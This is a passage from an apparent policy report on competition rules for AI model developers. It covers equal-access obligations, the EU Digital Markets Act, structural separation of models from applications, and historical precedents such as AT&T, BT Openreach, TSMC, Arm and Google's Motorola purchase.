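The law could instead require the developer to sell the subscription itself wholesale. The developer would subtract from its $200 price the $30 it saves by not serving the end user, and charge a rival $170 for the same monthly allowance. The rival could then match the $200 price and balance its own heavy users against its light ones. Anthropic's ban on outside coding tools running on flat-rate Claude subscriptions would be hard to defend under this rule. But if all the rival's users were heavy and computing cost the developer $240 per user, the developer would lose $70 on each, as much as it loses on its own heavy users. It would probably respond by reducing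 the allowance for everyone.

### Whether the Digital Markets Act covers AI models

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022) sets rules for "gatekeepers", very large companies whose services other businesses depend on. Unlike ordinary competition law, these rules apply before anyone has proved an abuse. Two of them resemble the pledges that companies building on AI models want from model developers.

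Article 6(2) prohibits a gatekeeper from competing with its business users by using non-public data that they or their customers generate on its service. The ban extends to data that the gatekeeper infers from their commercial activity, so it would probably cover token counts as well as prompts.

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) forbids a gatekeeper from favouring its own products, but only in ranking and the related indexing and crawling. It would apply if Google placed its own coding tool above Cursor in search results, but not if Google responded slowly to Cursor's requests to its models. Article 6(12) requires fair and non-discriminatory conditions of access, but only to app stores, search engines and social networks. Ramzanali and Wheeler write that the DMA's bans map directly onto AI's problems "in principle". The bans do fit in principle, but the DMA would have to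 be amended to guarantee equal access to a model.

The DMA also applies only to services that the European Commission has designated, and the Act's categories do not include AI models. An AI feature inside a designated service, such as Google Search, is already covered. The European Commission's *DMA Review* says that a separate AI service might qualify as a virtual assistant, which the Act defines as software that responds to requests by giving access to other services or controlling devices. ChatGPT might fit that definition because it can open other companies' apps, but an API that returns a repaired program to a coding company fits it less well.

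Kirkwood's *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes* (2026) reports that many companies and campaigners wanted the European Commission to extend the DMA to AI. The Commission proposed no amendments. In its *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), it promised only to keep assessing whether to designate some AI services and update the obligations.

EU regulators have since moved closer to regulating the companies that sell models. *European Commission designates Microsoft and Amazon cloud services as gatekeepers under DMA* (Kitson, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had designated Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure as the first cloud gatekeepers. Many customers buy Claude through those services. It is unclear whether the designations cover the models sold there. Even if they do, Article 6(2) would restrict how Amazon and Microsoft use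 customers' data, not how Anthropic uses it. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, promised more investigations into AI and cloud services, according to *EU plans further AI, cloud services scrutiny under DMA* (The News International, 2026).

The Commission also designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. OpenAI must now assess risks, accept independent audits and give access to data, according to *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). These duties do not entitle a startup to the same model or price that OpenAI's own products get.

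### What Congress has done

The American Innovation and Choice Online Act was the closest American equivalent to the DMA. It would have barred the largest platforms from favouring their own products, discriminating among similar business users, or using those users' non-public data to compete with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022, but the full Senate never voted on it. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2023, but it again failed to pass.

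Ramzanali and Rajan think the bill would probably have covered AI models. But the FTC and the Justice Department would first have had to jointly designate each platform, and Ramzanali and Rajan prefer a rule that applies to all model developers from the start. In March 2026, Brookings judged that Congress was unlikely to pass such a law in the current political climate.

Congress has since paid more attention to AI safety than to access. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* describes a House bill of March 2026 on transparency. Another House bill, introduced in July, would require outside audits of leading developers and let the Commerce Department suspend a model's deployment in an emergency (Whitford 2026, *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*). Neither bill would require equal access, though auditors who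 can see a developer's records could later help enforce such a requirement.

States could act on their own, as Ramzanali and Wheeler suggest and as California did with its 2018 net neutrality law. However, the White House wants a national framework that overrides state AI laws. Depending on its wording, that framework could block a state neutrality rule.

### Objections and replies

Developers say they often have too little computing capacity to serve everyone. Suppose a developer can process 100 units of work an hour, while its own products want 60 and outside customers want 90. If it serves its own products first, customers get 40 units, less than half of what they want. Under an equal-access rule, both would get two-thirds of what they want, or 40 units for the developer's products and 60 for customers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite an FTC finding of similar favouritism by a large cloud company,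 which gave a startup lower priority for leading chips than a model developer it had partnered with.

Equal access may still leave customers with very little computing capacity. A developer also uses its chips to train new models, and training does not count as a customer under the draft. The developer could move capacity from the API to training and cut everyone's service equally without breaking any rule. To prevent this, a regulator would have to decide how much research a developer may do, which few supporters of equal access want.

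Volume discounts are similarly difficult for an equal-access rule. Banning them all would make little sense, because large customers can be cheaper to serve when their demand is easier to predict. But a developer's own product may be its largest user. A 40% discount for anyone who uses more than $1 billion of the model a year would formally be open to everyone, even if only that product qualified. The rule should therefore allow a discount only if the developer proves that it reflects real savings.

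Publishing every discount could also discourage discounts, because a developer that must show each price cut to its rivals and extend it to every similar customer has less reason to offer one. In 1993, Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete makers charged individual customers, and prices rose by 15% to 20% within a year. Developers could instead report their discounts to a regulator in confidence, but customers would then have to trust the regulator to notice unfair ones.

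Some unequal treatment protects the public. For example, a developer may want to restrict a model that is very good at finding security flaws to companies it has vetted. The draft's exception for malicious activity would probably allow that. It is less clear that the exception would allow Anthropic to degrade a Mythos model for customers who use it to develop AI, since building AI software is neither fraudulent nor illegal. Anthropic could argue that the limit was reasonable anyway, but a regulator would have to separate its safety motive from its commercial one. The regulator could start by asking whether Anthropic's own product teams had the same limit.

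Delay may be the most serious practical problem. The Commission opened its cloud investigations in November 2025, and Amazon and Microsoft have until about June 2027 to comply. Claude Code matched Cursor's market share in less time than that. The Commission had to build a case for each cloud service because, as *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) acknowledges, neither met the DMA's numerical thresholds. Enforcement is also slow. By April 2026 the Commission had opened seven investigations into breaches of the DMA. Two had ended in fines and four were still running.

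The Commission replies that ordinary competition cases would have taken longer, and *TeliaSonera* supports this. The alleged margin squeeze ended in 2003, and the Court of Justice didn't rule on it until 2011. An equal-access law could reduce the damage from such delays by requiring a developer to keep serving a customer during a dispute. That would have helped Windsurf, but it would do less for a company facing a margin squeeze, because a regulator would need the developer's cost data before it could order a different price.

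The last objection, that sharing weakens the incentive to invest, comes from *Trinko*. A developer that spends billions on a model may spend less if it has to give competitors the same access its own products get. But the proposed rule does not cap the API price, so a developer with a better model could still charge everyone more for it. It would mainly lose the ability to sell its own products cheaply while charging rivals the full price.

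An equal-access law could also encourage application companies to invest by making a developer's promise not to squeeze them believable. The platform owner in Farrell and Katz's model could not make that promise believable on its own. The benefit depends on the regulator being able to detect a squeeze, and a badly designed test could lead developers to raise the price of popular subscriptions without helping their rivals.

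## The view that only structural separation will do

An equal-access law works only if a regulator can tell when a developer has broken it. The legal scholar Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC from 2021 to 2025, argued in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019) that regulators often can't. She argued that the law should instead bar the owner of a dominant platform from competing with the businesses that depend on it. Her examples were Amazon, Google, Facebook and Apple, which each ran a platform and also sold their own products on it. A developer that sells both an API and a coding tool has the same two roles.

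### Khan's argument

A conduct rule, such as an equal-access law, governs how a company treats its customers but leaves it with an incentive to treat them badly. Structural separation removes that incentive by forbidding the owner of a platform to own businesses that compete on it. If Anthropic did not own Claude Code, it would lose token fees by slowing down Cursor's requests, without gaining any programmers as customers.

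The inequality used earlier for contracts, G ≤ q(D + V), shows how separation differs from other remedies. Audits raise q, the chance of detection, and fines or damages raise D. Separation lowers G, the profit from breaking the promise. If a developer could gain $900 million and had a one in ten chance of being caught, it would have to risk losing $9 billion before the promise became believable. If separation cut the gain to $20 million, the risk of losing $200 million would be enough.

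Khan expects the chance of detection to be low. She cites the FCC, which had to decide in 1971 how telephone companies could enter the new field of data processing. It thought that "subtle forms of favoritism" would be "numerous and difficult to detect", and that even the injured company might not know about them. A company that does notice may be afraid to complain about a supplier it can't do without. One proposal would send complaints to a special tribunal, like the American one for disputes between cable operators and independent channels. Cases there take about half as long as a monopolisation case in court. Khan replies that a channel can easily see that a cable operator has dropped it, whereas digital platforms can discriminate in ways that are much harder to spot.

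A regulator enforcing separation mostly has to establish who owns and controls a company, which is simpler than establishing why an answer arrived late. Khan accepts that the rule will prohibit some harmless behaviour but thinks the clarity is worth it.

Equal service would also not stop a platform from learning from its customers. A marketplace could rank every seller fairly and still use their sales figures to decide what to copy. The usual remedy is a data firewall, but Khan doubts that outsiders can police how information moves inside a company whose business is combining data. After a full separation, the platform would still see its customers' figures but would have no competing product to improve with them.

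Khan's other concern is that a company will use profits from a dominant business to undercut rivals in a new one. The FCC worried that the fees data-processing companies paid for telephone lines could subsidise a competitor, the telephone company's own data-processing arm. Cursor was in a similar position in 2025, when its token fees helped pay for the models behind Claude Code.

Khan would apply separation only to companies that control a route to market with no good substitute and whose dominance is likely to last. On that test, the case against model developers is incomplete. OpenAI had half of the enterprise market at the end of 2023 and 27% two years later, according to the Menlo figures that Ramzanali and Rajan cite, so a leading position in models has not yet lasted long. A coding company also gains little when other companies use the same model, whereas each new shopper makes a marketplace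 more valuable to its sellers. But training a leading model is so expensive that few companies can try, and Ramzanali and Rajan warn that one developer might keep the lead if models became better than people at improving models.

### Who has applied the argument to AI

Few people have called for separating models from applications, and no detailed plan for doing so appears to be public. The most direct proposal is in *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. It lists several possible separations. One would keep foundation model developers out of other AI markets, while others would stop cloud companies from developing models and chip designers from investing in AI developers. The proposal is one paragraph long and leaves open whether a chat assistant counts as another market.

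Senator Bernie Sanders was more forceful but no more specific. Axios' *Sanders says OpenAI should be broken up* (2025) reports that he answered "I do" when asked whether the government should break up OpenAI. He did not say where he would divide it, and his worries ranged from job losses to AI that escapes human control, so he was not necessarily endorsing Khan's reasoning. OpenAI replied that it was competing in a field long shaped by much larger companies and had grown because people found its products useful.

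Others accept Khan's diagnosis but don't call for structural separation. Brookings notes that Kshirsagar, the Princeton lawyer, urged policymakers to watch for conflicts of interest as developers move into applications. Ramzanali and Rajan call the conflict inherent but propose a neutrality rule that would leave it in place. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) compared separate and integrated ownership of AI chips and cloud computing. They thought separate ownership offered robust competition between the two layers, but that integration might bring substantial technical benefits. They left the choice between the two to an expert regulator.

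### Four ways to separate a developer

Forms of separation differ in how much of the motive to discriminate they remove. Full divestiture splits a company into businesses with different owners. A line-of-business ban bars a company from a named market but otherwise leaves it whole. Moving the product into a separate subsidiary gives it its own accounts and officers but keeps the same owner. Functional separation keeps platform and product under one owner but in units with separate staff, systems and incentives.

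The table applies each form to a developer with a chat product and a coding agent. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and whoever holds them can run it.

| | Weights | Chat product | Coding agent | Data on API customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full divestiture | Model company | New owner | New owner | Model company |
| Ban on coding tools | Developer | Developer | Sold or closed | Developer, which has no coding tool |
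| Separate subsidiary | Parent | Subsidiary | Subsidiary | Parent, with no special access for the subsidiary |
| Functional separation | Model unit | Product unit | Product unit | Model unit, behind a data firewall |

Under full divestiture, Anthropic would keep the weights and the API, while an independent company would own Claude Code and buy tokens on the same terms as Cursor. Anthropic could instead give the new company a copy of the weights, which would let it run the current model at cost. But the copy would soon be out of date, and the company would then have to buy access to newer models or become a model developer itself.

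A ban on coding tools would be less disruptive, because Anthropic could keep its chat product. Such a ban would fit what Schinkel and van Oosten, in *Breaking up Big Tech*, call "smart cuts", which insulate a platform's core functions while doing as little damage as possible to the benefits of a large network. But a chat assistant can also write programs, so a regulator would have to decide how much programming help counts as a coding tool.

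In 1971, the FCC let telephone companies sell data processing only through a subsidiary with its own books, officers, staff and equipment, and required them to offer independent companies the same lines on the same terms. The subsidiary could not use the parent's name or symbols, because the FCC thought the association would put pressure on customers. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have to move Claude Code into a subsidiary and rename it. But the subsidiary's profits would still go to Anthropic's shareholders, so Anthropic would gain whenever a programmer left Cursor for the subsidiary's product. Khan doubts that anything short of full separation would be enough, and she would make a dominant platform prove that a subsidiary was harmless.

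Functional separation would be the easiest for a developer to adopt and the easiest to undo. It could at least weaken managers' motive to favour the company's own product, for example if bonuses in the API unit depended only on that unit's results.

Even full divestiture would need an equal-access rule, because the model company could otherwise sign an exclusive contract with the new owner of Claude Code and treat everyone else as badly as before. Khan notes that American lawmakers and regulators usually combined separation with a duty to serve everyone on equal terms.

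Divestiture also would not remove every reason to cut off a customer. Anthropic said it withheld Claude from Windsurf because OpenAI was about to buy the company, and that reason would have been just as strong if Anthropic had never made a coding tool. Separation would end Farrell and Katz's investment squeeze, which requires the platform's owner to have its own application, but the owner of the weights could still squeeze customers by raising the token price.

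### When owners kept control by other means

An early American example of separation involved coal. By 1900, six companies owned 90% of the country's anthracite, and the railways that controlled the mines also carried the coal. Independent mines complained that the railways would not supply them with enough wagons. Congress responded with the "commodities clause" of the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railways from carrying goods, except timber, across state lines if they had mined or made the goods or had any interest in them. The ban took effect in May 1908.

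The railways had bought many of the mines with encouragement from the states, and they fought the clause in court. The Supreme Court upheld it in 1909 but read it narrowly. A railway could still carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before the journey, and it could own shares in a genuinely separate mining company. One railway then set up a coal company that shared its directors and offices. The railway's vice-president was the coal company's president, and the railway dictated the terms of the contract between the two companies.

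The Court ruled against arrangements of this kind in 1911, 1915 and 1920. By the 1920s it was clear that common control broke the law whatever its legal form, but by then the clause had been in force for more than a decade. Railways continued to dominate the coal business, and some observers partly blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks with interests in both industries. The coal cases suggest that control can be nearly as hard to establish as favouritism, even if ownership may be easier to check.

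Banks found a simpler way around a similar rule. A 1956 law barred companies that owned two or more banks from owning commercial businesses. By 1970 the six largest American banks had each set up a holding company that owned only one bank. Congress then extended the law to those companies.

India applied separation to online shopping. Rules issued in December 2018, which took effect the following February, barred foreign-owned marketplaces from hosting sellers in which they or their group companies held a stake. The rules also treated a seller's stock as controlled by the marketplace if the seller bought more than a quarter of it from the marketplace or its group companies. Cloudtail, one of the largest sellers on Amazon's Indian site, belonged to a joint venture in which Amazon held 49%. Amazon cut its stake in the venture to 24%, and Cloudtail soon resumed selling on the site.

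Internal Amazon documents from before and after the change, described by Reuters in February 2021, showed that about 35 of the site's more than 400,000 sellers accounted for around two-thirds of its sales in early 2019. Amazon had indirect stakes in the two largest. Amazon said it complied with Indian law and treated sellers fairly. Amazon and its partner closed the joint venture in 2022. The rules also aimed to protect India's small shopkeepers and did not apply to Indian-owned rivals, so they were not a clean test of separation.

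A ban on owning coding tools would invite similar workarounds. A developer could hold a minority stake in a coding company, supply it on exclusive terms, or hire its leaders without buying the business, as Google did in its $2.4 billion Windsurf deal. A ban would have to cover all these forms of control, and someone would have to investigate each new arrangement.

### When separation opened a market

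The history of American television gives this view some support. Between 1957 and 1968, independent producers' share of the national networks' evening programmes fell from 33% to 4%. In 1970 the FCC barred ABC, CBS and NBC from syndicating their own programmes (selling them to other stations for repeat broadcast) and from taking a financial interest in the independent programmes they aired. Over the next 20 years, the number of independent stations rose from 65 to 340, and the three networks' share of the evening audience fell from 90% to about 62%. Khan counts this as a success. But cable and satellite television spread in the same years, so these figures don't show how much of the change was due to the rules. The FCC ended the rules in 1995.

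The break-up of AT&T's Bell System is the best-known case. AT&T owned most of America's local telephone networks as well as the dominant long-distance service and a major equipment maker. The government sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T refused rivals local connections and gave them inferior maintenance. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up the local companies, which it did on 1 January 1984. Seven regional companies took over the local networks. The settlement barred them from long-distance service, equipment manufacturing and information services, and required them to give every long-distance company access "equal in type, quality, and price" to AT&T's.

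AT&T's share of long-distance revenue fell from about 90% in 1984 to just over half in 1995, according to the FCC. Long-distance prices fell too, although much of that drop came from regulators moving part of the cost of local networks onto customers' monthly bills. The decree therefore opened long-distance service to competition, but the local service it depended on remained close to a monopoly. A similar decree for AI might produce more competition among coding tools but not among models.

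The decree also needed a great deal of supervision. Judge Harold Greene oversaw it for 12 years, deciding whether the market had changed enough to relax each ban. In 1987 his court warned that if the regional companies entered information services, they could charge rivals more for lines, slow their connections, design services around network changes that were not yet public, and study rivals' traffic patterns. A model developer could do the same with token prices, response times, unreleased models and usage data.

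In 1990 an appeals court rejected the ban on information services because it lacked specific evidence of abuse in that market. Congress replaced the decree in 1996 with a law that let the regional companies offer long-distance service with the FCC's approval and required all local companies to connect with their rivals. Khan cites a later assessment that the promised competition "never arrived" because regulators allowed the companies to merge. In 2005 one of the regional companies bought AT&T.

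### When the owner stayed the same

The FCC gradually dropped its requirement that telephone companies offer data processing through separate subsidiaries. In 1980 it limited the requirement to the two largest companies, AT&T and GTE, after others complained that it was inefficient. In 1986 it decided that the public had lost too much efficiency and innovation because of the rules, and replaced them with equal-access duties. A federal appeals court twice found that the FCC had not properly explained why those duties would be enough to prevent discrimination.

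BT, Britain's former state telephone monopoly, owned most of the lines into homes and sold broadband over them in competition with companies that rented the same lines. In September 2005 it avoided a possible break-up by giving the regulator, Ofcom, legally binding undertakings. BT put the lines into a new division called Openreach, which had its own management and offered rivals the same products as BT's own retail business, at the same prices and through the same ordering systems.

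Rivals had installed their own equipment on only about 200,000 lines at the end of 2005, and on more than five million three years later. Lower rental prices, which Ofcom had also pushed for, account for some of that growth, but the growth is still the best evidence that functional separation can help companies that depend on a competitor's network.

But Ofcom concluded in 2016 that Openreach still had an incentive to make decisions in BT's interest, especially about where to invest. In March 2017 it fined BT £42 million because Openreach had wrongly reduced the compensation it paid rivals for installing business lines late. That month BT agreed to turn Openreach into a separate company with its own staff and a majority-independent board. BT still owns Openreach and controls its overall budget. Openreach has since brought fibre to most British homes, but competition from new networks also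 pushed it to build.

Model developers are harder to separate than BT was. Ofcom could define a telephone line precisely and compare how long BT and its rivals waited for one, and the line changed little from year to year. A developer's model unit might release several models a year. It would also decide which skills to invest in training, and a model trained to use one company's tools could favour that company even if its rivals got the same price and speed.

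### The case against a ban

Hagiu, Teh and Wright (2022), in *Should platforms be allowed to sell on their own marketplaces?*, modelled a law that forbids a platform to both host other sellers and sell its own products. They found that the ban can leave consumers worse off even if the platform would otherwise copy sellers' products and steer shoppers towards its own. In the situations they consider most realistic, rules against copying and steering do better than a ban.

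One reason is that the platform's own product limits what independent sellers can charge. Suppose the best independent coding tool is worth $100 a month to a programmer, the developer's tool $90 and the next-best independent tool $70, and each costs $20 to supply. If the developer sells its tool at cost, a programmer gains $70 by buying it, so the seller of the best independent tool can charge at most $30. If a ban removes the developer's tool, the next-best independent tool, sold at cost, offers a gain of only $50, so the seller of the best one can charge up to $50.

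A ban would also force the platform's owner to choose which business to keep. A developer that earned most of its money from its chat product might close its API, which would hurt application customers far more than a rival product does. The law could require the developer to keep the API open, but that requirement would need all the same provisions and enforcement as an equal-access rule.

Other models give mixed results. Etro (2023), in *e‐Commerce platforms and self‐preferencing*, surveys recent theory and concludes that the conditions for harmful entry by a marketplace are rarely met. If independent sellers already compete hard, a marketplace profits from adding its own version of a product only when shoppers benefit too. In a separate model, Etro, who discloses consulting work for Amazon, finds that the effect depends on whether demand for the marketplace's own products is more or less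 sensitive to price than demand for outside sellers' products. If it is less sensitive, a marketplace that also sells charges outside sellers a lower commission and consumers benefit. If it is more sensitive, the commission rises and consumers lose. Bedre-Defolie and Anderson, in *Online trade platforms*, set out conditions in which running a marketplace while selling on it can harm both consumers and sellers.

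All of this research concerns marketplaces that earn a commission on sales. A model developer charges for an input instead, and users can buy Cursor without visiting Anthropic's website, so the results apply to AI only roughly. But they still weaken the claim that combining the two roles is always harmful.

Separation can also raise prices by adding a second profit margin. Suppose a developer has the only good model and the only good coding agent, and spends $20 a month on computing for each subscriber. No one would subscribe at $100 a month, and each dollar off that price adds 1,000 subscribers. The developer earns the most by charging $60, which brings in 40,000 subscribers and a monthly profit of $1.6 million.

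If the coding agent then becomes a separate company, the model company's most profitable price for a month's tokens is $60. The coding company adds its own margin and charges $80. Only 20,000 people subscribe, and the two companies together earn $1.2 million, so users and owners both lose. Khan acknowledges this loss but thinks more innovation by independent companies may outweigh it.

She could draw a better reply from the numbers. If several equally good coding companies competed, they would have to sell at the $60 they paid for tokens, and users would pay no more than before. The extra margin therefore matters most where one product has no close rival. Coding is not such a market today, since Cursor, Claude Code and GitHub Copilot have similar shares.

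The technical objection is more specific to AI. A developer can train a model on the same commands that its coding agent uses and, where users allow it, learn from the agent's failures. After a split, the two companies would have to arrange this by contract and agree on who owned the results. Other coding companies could fairly complain if the model company worked this closely only with its former coding business, but if it had to do so with everyone, it might do less of this work overall.

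Narechania and Sitaraman point out that cable companies once made a similar argument, claiming they could not offer good broadband without controlling both the wires and the internet service. They warn that such technical claims are hard to separate from the companies' financial interests. Khan would ask whether consumers want to choose the two products separately, as a court did when Microsoft defended combining its browser with Windows. Many programmers do, since they use tools such as Cursor that let them pick a model.

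Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, objects more broadly to regulating AI before anyone has shown harm. He argues that partnerships between large technology platforms and independent AI developers most likely reflect an efficient division of labour, with the platforms supplying money and computing power. He writes about cloud deals and investments, not developers' own applications. If anything, the success of those partnerships suggests that separately owned companies can work together closely on AI.

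Separation might also reduce investment in models. Khan accepts that a platform's owner will invest less if it can't profit from neighbouring markets, but she argues that outsiders are more likely to produce radical innovations and that competition from them makes established companies innovate too. She adds that the balance will vary by industry. Anthropic would lose less than the whole of Claude Code's $2.5 billion in annual recurring revenue. If an independent Claude Code spent two-thirds of its revenue on Claude, Anthropic would still collect about $1.7 billion. But that income would be less secure, because the new company could switch to Gemini.

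Founders might lose a valuable way to sell their companies. OpenAI agreed to pay about $3 billion for Windsurf before the deal collapsed, and a ban on model developers owning coding tools would have prevented that offer. Khan replies that a platform could still buy companies in markets that do not depend on it, and that startups would attract more investment if they no longer feared being copied by their supplier. That reply is weaker in AI because so many new products depend on models. A ban covering all of them would rule out some of the richest buyers for a large share of startups.

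Another problem is that separation is slow. AT&T gave up its local companies almost ten years after the government sued, whereas the lead in enterprise AI changed hands within two years. Khan would have Congress establish the principle and let an expert agency design each separation, with a review every two or three years. Frequent reviews would help the rules keep up with the market, but they would also give developers a regular chance to argue for removing them. Investors in an independent coding company would have to consider that the developer might be allowed to compete with it again.

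A developer that wanted to make a credible promise could sell its coding agent without waiting for Congress to require it. The sale alone would not be convincing, because the developer would still have the model and the engineers and could build another agent within months. But the buyer, like the buyer of the bakery in the earlier example, could insist that the developer promise not to compete for a few years, and courts would probably accept that promise as an ancillary restraint. The buyer would also have the money and the motive to sue if the developer broke the promise, although other coding companies would benefit only as long as the buyer chose to enforce it.

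## Whether platform owners have kept promises they made freely

The owners of older platforms have sometimes promised, without an order from any court or regulator, to stay out of other companies' markets or to treat those companies fairly. Two such promises lasted more than thirty years. Others failed much sooner, and a few were worded so loosely that it is hard to say whether the owners kept them.

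### Two companies that promised not to sell chips

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes chips that other companies, such as Apple and Nvidia, design and sell. When Morris Chang founded it in 1987, a chip designer without a factory usually had to rent capacity from a manufacturer that sold chips of its own. TSMC offered only to make chips for other companies. The fullest wording of its pledge, in a company profile on the recruitment site Jobstreet, is that it chooses "not to design, manufacture or market any semiconductor products under its own name". TSMC says on its website that it has never competed against its customers.

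Customers would notice at once if TSMC broke its promise not to sell chips under its own name, and it appears to have sold none in 39 years. However, TSMC owns about 35% of Global Unichip, which designs chips to order and competes for that work with some of TSMC's customers. Those chips carry other companies' names, so TSMC has kept the promise as worded, though a strict customer might have wanted it to cover affiliates too.

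TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in August 2022 that the company's 2,000 researchers could design products but that it never made its own, according to Lee, in *TSMC CEO*. The following May he asked an audience whether they would give their designs to a company that could also design chips. He contrasted TSMC with Intel and Samsung, which he said could thrive without manufacturing for others, as Lu reported in *TSMC leader highlighted "trust" as a key success ingredient*. TSMC could not, because practically all its revenue comes from companies protected by its pledge not to compete with customers. It made 12,682 products for 534 customers in 2025, according to its *Company Profile*. If it launched a phone chip, it might gain part of one market, but it would give every customer a reason to look for another manufacturer.

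Some customers have switched suppliers partly because their supplier competed with them. Apple once relied on Samsung, which sold competing phones, to make its iPhone chips. It began shifting the work to TSMC in 2014. Apple had technical reasons too, but it had also spent years suing Samsung for copying its products.

TSMC has clearly promised not to enter its customers' markets, but the pledge doesn't limit what it may charge them. On price, Wei has only offered reassurance. In June 2026 he said that TSMC would not suddenly raise prices by 400%, as some memory-chip makers had, because it cared more about customers' trust. KrASIA's *TSMC "not afraid of competition"* also reports that he admitted envying the memory-chip makers' profit margins.

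Arm, a British company that designs processors, made a similar promise. It licenses its designs to chip companies such as Qualcomm and Nvidia, which pay it a royalty on each chip they sell. *Arm Makes Chips!* (Babbage, 2026) traces Arm's policy of not selling chips to 1991 and its founding chief executive, Robin Saxby, who said "We'll make chips over my dead body." Like TSMC's policy, it was easy to check, and it protected the companies that supplied nearly all of Arm's revenue.

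In March 2026, Arm abandoned its practice of not selling its own chips when it announced the AGI CPU, a processor for AI data centres. *Arm to Sell Its Own Chips for First Time* (King, 2026) describes a chip with up to 136 cores, made by TSMC, that competes with products from Intel and AMD. Meta worked with Arm on the design and is the main customer. Arm plans to release further chips every 12 to 18 months, according to ARY News' *Arm unveils new AI chip*.

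The chip also puts Arm in competition with some of its licensees. eWeek's *'A Defining Moment'* names Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Google and Amazon mostly use their Arm-based processors in their own data centres and rent out the computing power, so the overlap is partial. But OpenAI, one of the AGI CPU's early customers, could run work on Arm's chip that it might otherwise have run on Google's or Amazon's.

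Arm had a clear financial motive to sell its own processors. If a licensee sells a processor for $1,000 and pays a 5% royalty, Arm receives $50. If Arm sells the processor itself, it receives $1,000 and could keep several times the royalty after paying for manufacturing and development. Demand for AI data centres made the total difference far larger than it had been when Saxby set the policy.

Arm's potential losses are less obvious. TechCentral.ie observes that Arm needs its licensees more than they need Arm, which ought to have protected them. It cites a long legal dispute in which Arm argued that Qualcomm needed a new licence for chip designs it had acquired with another company. The court largely sided with Qualcomm. But leaving Arm altogether means moving a licensee's products and all their software to a different kind of processor, which takes years, so licensees could not quickly punish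 Arm for its new chip even if they resented it. Some of Arm's customers also wanted the chip, which Arm developed at the request of Meta and OpenAI.

### How Intel reassured other companies without a public promise

Intel made the main processor in most personal computers in the 1990s and needed other companies to supply the products that made a faster processor worth buying, such as software, graphics cards and modems. *Platform Owner Entry and Innovation in Complementary Markets* (Gawer and Henderson, 2007) found that Intel did not think it had the skills to enter all these markets, so it wanted many outside companies to enter them. But those companies had good reason to fear that Intel would squeeze their profits once they had invested.

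Intel dealt with that fear through the way it organised its work. Its managers called increasing processor sales "Job 1" and making money from other products "Job 2". They gave much of Job 1 to the Intel Architecture Lab, which did not have to earn a profit. The lab helped develop shared technologies such as USB, the standard for plugging devices into a computer, and Intel let others use many of them royalty-free. An outside company could discuss its plans more comfortably with the lab's engineers than with people whose bonuses depended on a competing product.

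This kind of arrangement would be the easiest for an AI developer to copy, but it is hard to say whether Intel kept its word, because it never publicly named the markets it would stay out of. It did become a leading supplier of motherboards and of chipsets, the chips that connect a processor to the rest of a computer, at the expense of companies that already made them. Intel wanted those products to be ready when each new processor was, so its entry served Job 1 as well as Job 2.

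Even under this arrangement, a company that trusted Intel's Architecture Lab could lose access to technical information it needed because of a dispute with another part of Intel. In 1997 Intel stopped giving advance technical information to Intergraph, a computer maker that was in a patent dispute with it. Intel did the same to Digital and put similar pressure on Compaq. The FTC sued in 1998, and Intel settled the following year.

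### Google's promise to Android phone makers

Google announced on 15 August 2011 that it would buy Motorola Mobility, one of about 39 manufacturers making devices that ran on its Android software. The others would then be competing with a company their supplier owned. In *Supercharging Android* (2011), Google's chief executive, Larry Page, promised that Android would remain open and that Google would run Motorola "as a separate business". Google also answered "No" on a question-and-answer page when asked whether it would favour Motorola by giving it new versions of Android first or better functions.

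That is an unusually direct equal-access pledge. Google would have broken it by giving Motorola earlier versions, better features or more help than other manufacturers got. Google also said on its page that it would keep Android free of charge and continue to choose different manufacturers for the "lead" devices that introduced each new version.

Google largely seems to have kept its promise. While it owned Motorola, it chose LG to make its lead phones of 2012 and 2013, and Asus and Samsung to make tablets. But the separation had limits, since Google put one of its own people in charge of Motorola when the purchase closed in May 2012 (Converge Digest, *Google Seeks to Super Charge Android with Motorola Acquisition*, 2012). In January 2014, Google agreed to sell Motorola to Lenovo.

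The promise was hard to check. In November 2013, for example, Motorola's main phone received a new version of Android within three weeks of Google releasing it, well ahead of most other manufacturers' phones. Motorola had made few changes to Google's software, so it had less work to do before sending out an update. That plausibly explains the speed, but an engineer at a rival company could not rule out early help from Google.

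Google also had commercial and legal reasons to keep its promise. It earned 96% of its 2011 revenue from advertising and nothing from licensing Android, and it needed phone makers to put its search engine in front of users. Samsung, the largest of them, was helping to develop an alternative operating system. In May 2012 China's competition authority approved the Motorola purchase on condition that Google keep Android free and treat manufacturers equally for five years. Google would then have risked a penalty if it had favoured Motorola, so its good conduct is weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises.

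The promise also covered less than some manufacturers may have hoped. It concerned Motorola, which Google no longer owned by 2016. In October of that year, Google launched its own phone, the Pixel, with a new voice assistant that other manufacturers' phones did not get for several months. Google had also promised phone makers nothing about apps, so it was free to launch Google Photos in 2015, the entry that Foerderer and colleagues studied. A customer who wants protection from a developer's coding product should therefore ask for a promise about any coding product, including one the developer has yet to name.

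### What Amazon told Congress about sellers' data

Amazon sells its own brands on the same site as independent sellers, and it can see what those sellers earn. On 16 July 2019, Nate Sutton, an Amazon lawyer, testified to a US House subcommittee that "we do not use any seller data" to compete with sellers. When the chairman reminded him that he was under oath, he then said that Amazon did not use "individual seller data" to compete with them directly, according to the House Judiciary Committee (2022).

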